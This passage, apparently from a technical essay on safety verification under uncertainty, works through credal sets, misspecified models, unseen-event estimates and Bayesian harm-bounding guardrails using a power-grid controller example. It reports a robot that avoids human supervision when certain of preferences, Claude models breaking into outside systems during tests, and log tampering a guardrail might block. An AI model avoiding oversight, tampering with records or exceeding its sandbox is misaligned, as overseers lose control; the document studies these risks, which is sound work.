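This is less absurd than it seems as a description of belief. For any fixed s, the average over the two lamps is still 0.02, and a value of s that makes the fault lamp alarming makes the sound lamp reassuring. The range is wide because the engineers don't know how to interpret the reading.

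Using the range to make decisions can also cause *dynamic inconsistency*, in which later choices conflict with the plan that the same rule recommended earlier. Suppose replacing the transformer costs $5 million and a failure would cost $100 million. Before looking at the monitor, the engineers can compare whole plans. Never replacing has an expected cost of $2 million under every distribution in the set. Always replacing costs $5 million, and replacing only when one particular lamp lights could have an expected cost of as much as $6.2 million. Maximin therefore recommends keeping the transformer whatever the monitor shows. But once either lamp lights, keeping it has a worst expected cost of $15.5 million, so maximin recommends replacing it. Engineers who foresaw this would pay up to $3 million to avoid seeing the lamps, because that is the difference in expected cost between always replacing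 and never replacing.

The engineers could remove the inconsistency by keeping to their original plan, as in the coin toss with Ellsberg's urn. But they would then have to leave in place a transformer that, by their current beliefs, might have a 15.5% chance of failing. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on worst-case reasoning, changes the updating rule so that later choices stay consistent with the plan.

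### Sets that never narrow

An agent with a credal set can also fail to learn from evidence at all, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. If the passer-by had told the robot that the first 990 cupcakes were intact, Bayes' rule would still leave the ten-broken hypothesis in the set, and under that hypothesis the last ten would all be broken. Updating each distribution separately never gives any of them less weight than another.

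The same thing can happen with the tariff. Suppose customers respond weakly at 2 of the first 20 peaks. A common type of prior works like a record of n imaginary earlier peaks, m of them with a weak response, and gives an updated estimate of

(m + 2) / (n + 20).

If the credal set allows any n, it includes priors with n so large that 20 real peaks hardly change them, and the range stays at practically 0 to 1. If n is fixed at 2 and m can be anything from 0 to 2, the range also starts at 0 to 1, but the 20 peaks narrow it to between 0.09 and 0.18. After 200 peaks with 20 weak responses, it would be about 0.10 to 0.11.

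So a wide starting range is not a problem if the set leaves out the most stubborn priors. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. But excluding those priors is hard to justify. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Roger White and Aron Vallinder object that imprecise beliefs were meant to reflect only the evidence, and that the ways of escaping inertia seem to break that rule. Nothing in the tariff data favours n = 2 over n = 20, for which the range after 20 peaks would be 0.05 to 0.55. The tariff controller passes if the chance of a weak response is at most 0.3, so it would pass with n = 2 and fail with n = 20, and the result depends on the kind of arbitrary choice that credal sets were supposed to avoid.

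Halpern and Leung's weights are another way to avoid this problem, because distributions that predict the data badly lose influence. They stress that this is appropriate only if the process generating the observations is stable. Customers who learn to game the tariff would violate that condition.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, an adversary picks the outcome distribution from the chosen option's set. For certain classes of problem, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper limit on how far its total reward falls short of what the option with the highest lower expectation would guarantee. The agent can thus learn which option has the best worst-case expected reward without ever learning a probability for what the adversary will do.

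### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting without them. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is imprecise, ranging from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Right after you decide, they offer you bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know all this in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about the rain doesn't change. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so Elga considers it irrational to reject both.

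For someone with a precise probability p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has one of 25p − 10. A is attractive when p is below 60% and B when p is above 40%, so that person would accept at least one of them. With a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value could be as low as −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value turns both down.

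Elga considers the possible repairs and objects to each. Betting as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, avoids the problem, but if the evidence doesn't support a precise belief, it is odd for it to support precise betting odds. Another proposal is that rejecting A narrows your range to between 60% and 80%, so you then accept B. But you would be changing your mind about the weather because of a choice that has nothing to do with the weather. You could also plan to accept B after rejecting A. But once you have rejected A, B offers the same money as it would if A had never been offered, and Elga sees no reason why someone who cares only about money should treat the two situations differently.

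Levi accepted that a rational person might reject both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A short calculation supports them for maximin. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit rejecting both bets, but the rule permits this only if you ignore the bets you already hold and those you know are coming. If you have accepted A, taking B as well guarantees $5, while holding A alone could be worth −$5, so you take B. Since you can foresee this, you accept A in the first place. You don't need to change your beliefs or commit to a plan to do so.

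E-admissibility remains vulnerable to Elga's bets because it permits an agent to reject each bet separately. Looking ahead does not solve every problem for maximin either. In the transformer monitor example, it would lead the engineers to pay to remain ignorant, which seems a more serious problem for maximin than Elga's bets.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier does not have to choose between bets. It has to establish that

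Ē[harm] ≤ 0.006,

where "harm" is 1 if there is a blackout and 0 otherwise. This amounts to saying that every distribution in the set respects the limit. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* draws a similar line between two ways of using one credal set. It counts a choice as "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution, and as "subjectively rational" if its worst expected utility is at least as high. Unanimity often leaves two options unranked. That is a handicap for someone who must pick one, but a verifier can simply withhold the certificate.

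Elga's argument therefore does not affect the verifier's calculation. It also matters little that the worst case of a sum can be lower than the sum of the worst cases. Suppose a weak response to the tariff causes a blackout with probability 0.02q, and an adequate one causes a surge when the cheap period begins, with probability 0.01(1 − q). The upper bounds on these probabilities are 0.008 and 0.009, which add up to 0.017, but no single q produces both, and the upper bound on their sum is 0.014. A verifier that adds the separate bounds may reject a safe controller, but adding them won't make it pass an unsafe one.

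Dilation matters if the certificate has to hold given the latest readings. A bound for the whole winter, calculated before anyone looks at the monitor, still averages over both lamps. If the operators recalculate after looking, the upper probability of a transformer failure rises from 0.02 to 0.155. The new bound is correct for the credal set, but applying it could mean shutting down a controller whatever the reading. Dynamic inconsistency matters if the controller replans by maximin. The verifier must then examine what the controller will do after each reading, because it may not follow the plan that looked best at the start.

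Belief inertia is the worst of these problems for a verifier. An upper bound that no amount of data can lower is safe but useless, and the verifier will be tempted to shrink the set of probabilities until the controller passes.

The objections about choice apply again after verification, because someone still has to decide whether to run a controller that failed, run a different one or leave the grid as it is. Each option has its own range of risks.

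### Whether AI safety needs imprecision

Some recent papers claim that safe AI requires imprecise beliefs or incomplete preferences. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue for imprecise beliefs on the grounds that a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. Someone who gives the ace of spades a 1 in 52 chance is assuming a complete standard deck, and a Bayesian who doubts the deck still has to assign its possible contents probabilities that sum to 1. They want AI models to output credal sets or similar objects, and report that such models outperform Bayesian and other models at detecting unfamiliar images and matching confidence to accuracy.

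The experiments support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Calibration measures score one probability per prediction, and Manchingal and colleagues describe reducing a credal set to the distribution at its centre for comparison with other models. Good calibration after that step shows that training with credal sets can produce good single distributions, but not that a single distribution is inadequate. Manchingal and colleagues also concede that Bayesian models with priors over priors can represent this sort of ignorance, though they require a lot of computation, and they do not call for abandoning Bayesian methods. None of the experiments tests whether a bound on harm holds.

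*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing or defer to the person. Suppose the proposal is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, with equal probability, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the person knows the right answer but makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4 on average. A robot that was certain the proposal was worth 10 would expect 10 from acting and only 9 from deferring, so it would avoid supervision. The paper proves a general version of this result. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned only a best guess at the person's preferences never deferred.

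This is a good argument for uncertainty, but the uncertainty is ordinary Bayesian uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues say so when they respond to the criticism that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities. They reply that how a system learns is separate from what it learns, and that a system with precise probabilities can learn that someone's preferences are incomplete.

The argument for incompleteness starts with how developers train language models. They ask people which of two answers is better but don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. A person who cares about two things that conflict may weigh them differently each time, and so choose inconsistently. The robot interprets this inconsistency as error. If it is certain of the person's preferences, it then has no reason to defer, even though the person is rational.

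The bad result does not justify "requires", because it depends on the robot being certain. By the paper's own theorem, a robot that is uncertain about an error-prone person will sometimes defer. Allowing incomparable answers also helps less than it seems to. When there are several competing goals, the theorem shows that deferring to a rational person is never *dominated*, meaning that no other action is clearly better. But when the person's goals conflict, acting at once may be undominated too. The robot then has several permitted options and no rule for choosing the safe one, like someone using E-admissibility on Elga's bets. Designers who want it to defer in such cases have to add that instruction.

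## Unknown unknowns: what is missing from the model

A credal set removes the need for exact probabilities, but it still needs a complete list of outcomes. Every distribution in the set divides a total probability of 1 among the listed outcomes, so none of them assigns any probability to an outcome missing from the list, and the worst case over the set excludes it too.

Suppose the grid's engineers know nothing about customers and let the chance of a weak response be anything from 0 to 1. The upper probability of a blackout rises from 0.008 to 0.02 per winter. It can't rise further because the model only includes blackouts that follow a transformer failure. If surges in battery charging black out the region one winter in twenty, the true risk is at least 0.05.

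Because "blackout" is on their list of outcomes, they could add an allowance of up to ε for the probability of blackouts from causes they haven't thought of, such as battery surges. The upper bound would then be 0.008 + ε, but the model provides no basis for choosing ε. The allowance also covers only the harms listed in the specification, so a controller that prevented blackouts but damaged hospital equipment with unstable voltage would still pass.

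### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers call a hypothesis that means "something other than the possibilities listed" a *catch-all*. Adding one makes the list formally complete, but causes trouble as soon as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule updates the odds between hypotheses H and K on evidence E by

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)].

The last factor requires a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" predicts nothing definite.

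Suppose the engineers are tracking a dangerous condition, such as the main line running close to its limit. They think it occurs at either 30% or 80% of winter peaks, and they reserve a little probability for "something else". It then occurs at 50 of the first 100 peaks. If "something else" means another fixed rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the evidence favours it over the 30% rate by about 760 to 1. If it means a rate of 90%, the evidence favours the 30% rate by more than a billion billion to one. Once the engineers choose a meaning, "something else" becomes an ordinary, testable hypothesis, but their list of hypotheses is incomplete again because, for example, the rate might change during the winter.

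Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all is well defined for the person using it. That person would seem to need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those they cannot describe, to understand "none of the above". De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know useful things about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if you can't name another kind. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed can expect today's to fail without knowing what will replace them.

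De Canson's reply works for the catch-all's overall probability. The grid's engineers might find that, on comparable grids, a blackout from a cause missing from the operator's model occurred in one winter in 200. That would be a reasonable basis for setting ε at 0.005. But a verifier needs the probability of harm given what the controller does, and records from other grids don't show whether the tariff controller makes unlisted causes more or less likely than a conventional controller would.

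### When every hypothesis is false

The standard guarantees that a Bayesian will learn the truth require *realisability*, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses under consideration. When none of the hypotheses is true, the model is *misspecified*, but Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and that posterior is often very confident.

Suppose the dangerous condition really occurs at half of all peaks, independently each time, and the engineers allow only rates of 0.3 and 0.8, with equal probability and no catch-all. Each peak with the condition multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each peak without it multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The expected change in the logarithm of the odds over 100 peaks is

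100 × ½ [ln(0.3/0.8) + ln(0.7/0.2)] ≈ 13.6 nats,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. That corresponds to odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. The engineers are then almost certain that the condition occurs at 30% of peaks, when the true figure is 50%.

With different luck, they could become almost certain of the other wrong answer, 0.8. If the condition occurred at 60 of the 100 peaks, the odds would favour 0.8 by about 6,000 to 1. The evidence has roughly a one in ten chance of favouring 0.8 after 100 peaks.

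Bayes' rule gives no warning, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other. If the rate were 0.3, the chance of seeing the condition at 50 or more of 100 peaks would be about 1 in 45,000. An engineer who checked how well the favoured hypothesis fitted the data would notice that something was wrong. But this check works only if the omission has already affected the data, so it can't reveal a kind of battery surge that has never happened.

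Making the prior imprecise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the engineers use a credal set in which the initial probability of the 0.8 rate runs from 10% to 90%. After 50 occurrences in 100 peaks, every distribution in the set favours 0.3 by at least 89,000 to 1, so the whole set has converged on the same wrong rate. A verifier that ignored these probabilities and always assumed the worse rate, 0.8, would be safe in this example, but it would suffer from belief inertia.

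A more natural repair is to allow every rate from 0 to 1. The engineers would then learn the right answer, but they would still be assuming that the rate is fixed. If the condition occurred at none of the first 50 peaks and then, after households installed batteries, at all of the next 50, the engineers would again estimate a rate of about 0.5, even though the condition would be almost certain at the next peak.

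### Converging on the closest model

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in the 1960s where beliefs go when the model is wrong. His result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts data that come from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations y. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When the true rate is 0.5, the divergence is 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. The difference, 0.136 per peak, gives the 13.6 nats above.

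Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this set as the hypotheses, among those the prior allows, with the smallest divergence from the truth. Berk also showed that the set may contain several hypotheses, and that belief need not settle on one of them. Suppose the engineers had allowed only 0.3 and 0.7, which are equally far from the true rate of 0.5. Each peak would multiply the odds by 7/3 in favour of one rate or the other. After 55 occurrences in 100 peaks, the odds would favour 0.7 by about 4,800 to 1, but a later run of peaks without an occurrence could reverse that. The engineers' belief would keep swinging between near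 certainty in 0.3 and near certainty in 0.7.

The closest model in this sense may be a poor one for safety, because the divergence averages over everything the model predicts. Suppose a dangerous surge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each hour, and a harmless fluctuation occurs in half of all hours, independently of the surge. Model A gives the surge a probability of 1 in 10 million but is right about the fluctuation. Model B is right about the surge but gives the fluctuation a probability of 47%. After 10,000 hours with one surge and 5,000 fluctuations, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards model A by a factor of about 180,000. The surge is strong evidence against A, but B's small error about the fluctuation accumulates over thousands of hours and outweighs it. A verifier using A would understate the probability of a surge by a factor of 1,000.

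Belief may not even reach the closest model in any reasonable time. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the convergence result to models with infinitely many parameters. But *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) notes that such theorems need considerably stronger conditions than when the model is correct, and gives a simple example where convergence fails.

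In this example, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it picks a random position between −1 and 1 and a height that scatters around zero. On tails, it puts the point exactly at the origin. The task is to fit a curve to the points. The correct curve is a flat line at zero, which is among the candidates and starts with a substantial prior probability. The model's only false assumption is that the heights scatter equally at every position. Although the points at the origin lie exactly on the correct line, Bayesian learning with 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50 produced a wiggly curve that predicted new points badly. In the experiments, more data moved belief towards even more complicated models. Removing the points at the origin made the assumption about scatter true, and the method then worked well.

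Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the way Bayesian prediction averages over many models. Bayes' rule scores models by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the data. A mixture of bad curves can score better than any single curve in the model, including the flat line, while predicting the actual heights worse.

They propose raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, the *learning rate*. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary updating, and at η = 0 beliefs never change. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. They caution that more study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problem. A lower learning rate also can't add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the engineers who allowed only 0.3 and 0.8 would still favour 0.3, though by about 230 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1.

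### Adding a possibility after discovering it

Once somebody has thought of battery surges, the engineers can add them to the model, but ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for doing this. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes one. One of its examples is French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors did not know that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever.

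Under Karni and Vierø's rule, discovering a new possibility lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the engineers had given 0.005 to a transformer failure with a weak response, 0.015 to a failure with an adequate response, and 0.98 to no failure. If they now decide that a battery surge has a 0.01 chance of blacking out the region, they multiply each old probability by 0.99, getting 0.00495, 0.01485 and 0.9702. The total risk of a blackout rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, well above the limit of 0.006. The rule doesn't determine the 0.01, so the engineers have to get it from somewhere else.

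Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them go into your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning you a surprise party. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although both were on your original list. Similarly, if the engineers learn that household batteries charge when power is cheap, they may conclude that battery owners will draw less from the grid when power is expensive. A weak response to the tariff would then become less likely relative to an adequate one.

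A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, where the new possibility is first added with the ratios fixed, and ordinary evidence then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the split artificial, because no new evidence arrives between the steps. They accept the rule when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones being compared, but conclude that no general rule identifies which beliefs a discovery leaves unchanged. Engineers who add the risk of battery surges to an old certificate therefore also have to recheck parts of the model that seemed unrelated to batteries.

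Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, combine this kind of revision with a catch-all. They don't give the catch-all a definite probability. They split each new theory off from it and keep the ratios among the old theories' probabilities unchanged. This is more honest than inventing a number, but *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that restores a form of that guarantee.

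### Estimating how much remains unseen

People can sometimes tell that a surprise is likely without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that we learn to recognise situations where our awareness is more likely to be limited. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their own earlier theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe, and who act on a probability of such a discovery. Statistical methods can estimate such a probability if the past is a good enough guide.

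The *Good–Turing estimate* comes from the codebreaker Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. As McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount, Turing was studying three-letter sequences that German operators picked from a book for the Enigma cipher machine. He wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence was one they had used before. The estimate gives the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample:

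missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose the grid's operators log 10,000 hours and label each hour with one type of event, including "nothing unusual". If twelve types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that another hour will bring a type not in the log is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This works because 12 of the 10,000 hours have a type that appears nowhere else in the log, so any one of them would have brought a new type if it had come last.

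At 0.12% per hour, the chance of at least one new type of event over a 90-day winter (2,160 hours) would be more than 90%. Most new types will probably be harmless, but the estimate doesn't measure harm. If about one in 430 hours with a new type of event led to a blackout, that alone would use up the whole permitted risk of 0.006. The estimate also can't be divided among particular events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results about missing mass cover only the total probability of all unseen outcomes, not the chance of any single one.

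McAllester and Schapire show that the method's bias, its average error over many logs, is at most one divided by the number of observations, here 0.01 percentage points. Their guarantee for a single log is much weaker. At 95% confidence, it limits the missing mass only to about 9%, whatever the underlying distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates the worst-case squared error, which for 10,000 observations corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate. These figures allow for the least favourable distribution, so the error on a real grid may be much smaller. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can reliably keep the error small relative to the missing mass without some assumption about the distribution.

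The estimate also depends on how finely the operators classify events. If they recorded the exact voltage on every line, no two hours would match, and the estimated chance of something new would be 100%. With only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal", it would soon be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to machine learning by also counting conditions that have appeared too rarely to support reliable performance. This is more useful for a safety check, though the designers still have to define the conditions and choose how many examples are enough.

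The most fragile assumption is that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Events on a grid come in clusters, for example during storms, so 10,000 hours may contain far fewer than 10,000 independent observations. Conditions also change. If all 12 one-off events came in the last 1,000 hours, an estimate from those hours alone would be at least 1.2%, ten times the estimate from the full log. If households start installing batteries the day after the log ends, the log contains no evidence about the resulting surges.

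### Surroundings that respond to the system

Misspecification is common in statistics, but some of its causes are especially hard to remove in AI systems. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that realisability is implausible for AI systems in the open world. Such a system's environment contains the system itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses small enough to compute with could include an exact description of it. For example, an exact model of the grid would have to include the AI controllers of neighbouring grids and whatever those controllers predict about this one. Aryal and colleagues favour infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified.

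Other people and AI systems may also react to the controller's policy, not just to its past actions. Suppose the controller pays factories to cut their consumption whenever reserves run low. An owner who knows this could increase consumption beforehand to be paid for cutting it. The world models in Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition take only a state and an action as inputs. They can cover the owner's reaction, but only if the modeller realises that the state must include what owners expect the controller to do, or that the model must allow for every way owners might behave.

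Such reactions also make learning harder. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states Berk's theorem for data that do not depend on the learner's own actions, whereas a controller's actions affect its data. For example, customers might respond weakly at 10% of peaks if the controller rarely uses the high tariff, but at 40% if it uses the tariff often, because they get tired of it. The model assumes one fixed rate. While high tariffs are rare, the controller learns a rate of 10%, below the 30% at which it would fail verification. It therefore starts to use the tariff often, and the true rate rises to 40%.

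*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers this situation. The learner's beliefs concentrate near the hypotheses that best fit the data from its mix of actions so far, so the best fit can change as its behaviour changes. In this example, the estimate that justified using the tariff more often was accurate only while the controller used it rarely.

A formal model can even be wrong about the boundary of the environment. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. A proof that the Claude models could not affect anyone outside the tests would have depended on the same false assumption.

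Deployment then changes the conditions the engineers studied. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume this will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Testing beforehand has the same limitation, because the 10,000 logged hours describe the grid under its old controller. The estimate of 0.12% may not hold once the new controller has changed when people use power and which devices they buy.

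## Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior over world models

Even if the engineers' list of hypotheses does include the truth, they still have to act before they know which entry it is. Suppose the controller proposes sending extra power through an old line. Theory A, which has a posterior probability of 95%, puts the chance of a fire at 0.001. Theory B, with the remaining 5%, holds that the insulation has worn out, and puts the chance at 0.5. The Bayesian average is

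0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026.

A rule that blocks actions with an average risk above 0.03 would allow this one. But if theory B is true, the action's risk is 0.5, about 19 times its average risk.

0.026 is the right number for someone who cares only about the expected loss from this one action. But a safety specification may limit the risk under the conditions that actually hold, and the average doesn't show whether the action meets that limit.

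Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, called for safety guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, then proved that the risk under the true theory can be bounded without knowing which theory is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. A vote could override that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method looks for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes, blocks the action if the probability of harm under that theory is too high.

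### Independent observations

In these theorems, a theory τ is a complete candidate world model, which gives a probability distribution over observations. There are countably many distinct theories, one of which is the true theory τ*. The prior probability of τ is P(τ), and its posterior probability given the t observations so far, D, is P(τ | D). The situation and the proposed action together are x, and h(τ) is the probability of harm in x according to τ, given D.

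The cautious theory, τ̃, is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability:

τ̃ = argmax P(τ | D) h(τ).

Suppose the observations are independent draws from τ* and P(τ*) > 0. Then, with probability 1, there is some number N such that after N observations

h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃)

always holds. The proof is short. A classical theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on it exceeds every rival's. By definition, τ̃ has at least as large a product as τ*. If its posterior is no higher, its harm probability must be at least as high.

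For the old line, the products are 0.00095 for theory A and 0.025 for theory B. Theory B therefore sets the bound at 0.5 until its posterior falls below about 0.2%.

The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and the bound can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.3, for a product of 0.03, while a false rival has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.05, for a product of 0.045. The rival's product is larger, so the bound is the rival's harm probability of 0.05, a sixth of the true risk. In the long run the plain average also approaches the true risk, because the true theory ends up with nearly all the weight. The engineers therefore need the bound most when data are scarce, but its guarantee is weakest then.

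### Observations that depend on earlier ones

A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory be a distribution over whole sequences of observations. The posterior of the true theory may no longer tend to 1, but it is unlikely to collapse. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

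P(τ* | D) ≥ δ P(τ*) at all times.

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, τ*. Each observation multiplies W by the probability the weighted mixture of all the theories gave it, divided by the probability τ* gave it. This factor is at most 1 when averaged over the observations τ* generates, so W never grows on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If holding a share never makes money on average, the chance that its price ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20.

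The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α < δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

h(τ*) ≤ max { h(τ) : τ is in the kept set }.

This follows from the previous result. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α, and the true theory's posterior probably never falls below α.

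Suppose the tariff controller's engineers think the rate of weak responses is 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4, each equally likely, which makes the blackout risk 0.002, 0.005 or 0.008. The average risk is 0.005, so a guardrail that averages passes the controller immediately. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167, say 0.016. All three rates start in the kept set, so the bound is 0.008 and the controller fails. The engineers then run a trial of the tariff, and after ten peaks with one weak response, the 0.4 rate still has a posterior of 6.6% and the controller still fails. After 20 peaks with two weak responses, that posterior is down to 0.9%, so the guardrail drops the 0.4 rate, the bound falls to 0.005, and the controller passes.

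This is worst-case reasoning over a set of theories, but it avoids belief inertia because the evidence determines which theories belong to the set. The drawback is that the bound can fail, with probability up to δ. Here a failure would matter little, since even the worst rate gives only 0.008. On the old line, wrongly dropping theory B would mean accepting a risk of 0.5, so the engineers would want a much smaller δ, which lowers α and keeps pessimistic theories in the set for longer.

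A simpler bound doesn't require building the set. With the same probability, the true risk is at most the largest value of P(τ | D) h(τ) over all theories τ, divided by δ P(τ*). This bound is often useless. For the old line, with equal priors on the two theories and δ = 0.05, it is 0.025/0.025 = 1, and the risk can't exceed 1 anyway.

Keeping a set of theories can also help when the data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose the true theory counts actual blackouts, and a rival counts blackouts recorded in the control room's log. While the log works properly, both theories predict the same observations, so the evidence favours neither. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both. The guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the true theory treats tampering as harm.

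### How much prior probability the truth needs

Both sets of theorems require the prior to give the true theory a positive probability, P(τ*) > 0. With independent data, a theory whose prior probability is zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the posterior concentrates on the closest theory instead, the harm bound applies to the risk under that theory, and that risk may badly understate a rare danger, as it did with the model of surges.

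With dependent data, the guarantee also depends on the size of the true theory's prior, P(τ*), which nobody can calculate without knowing which theory is true. The engineers can choose α and δ, and the guarantee then covers any true theory whose prior is greater than α/δ. That is easy to arrange with three candidate rates. It is harder if the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory. A theory 100 bits long would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and with δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³² to cover it. The kept set would still be finite, but it could be enormous, and it would probably contain a theory on which almost any action causes harm.

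A better proof could not remove this dependence. Bengio and colleagues describe a true theory that gives the first observation a probability of δ and a rival that gives it a probability of 1. With probability δ, that observation occurs, and the odds on the true theory against its rival are multiplied by δ. Later evidence never restores those odds, because the two theories make the same predictions about everything after the first observation.

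### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten features, which could be active or inactive. An option's average reward was the number of its active features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and updated its beliefs after each reward. If a reward exceeded a limit set near the expected average reward of the best option, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Episodes lasted at most 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

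One guardrail had access to the true list and blocked any action whose real risk was above a threshold. It almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds, but they were frequent at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Risk on the grid also accumulates across actions over the winter. A total limit of 0.006, spread evenly over 90 evening peaks, allows about 0.00007 per peak.

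The Bayesian-average guardrail allowed no explosions at low thresholds and many at higher ones. The kept-set guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the Bayesian-average guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product-rule guardrail was about as cautious as the kept-set guardrail with a low α, although the data violated the product rule's independence assumption.

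Because the true list had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem provides a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the bound still held far more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5, so the cases where it held mostly involved less dangerous actions.

The experiment shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it doesn't show that the cautious method beats averaging with a strict threshold. It also doesn't test what happens when the true list is missing from the agent's hypotheses, because the list was among them in every episode.

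### Scientist AI and the cost of a posterior

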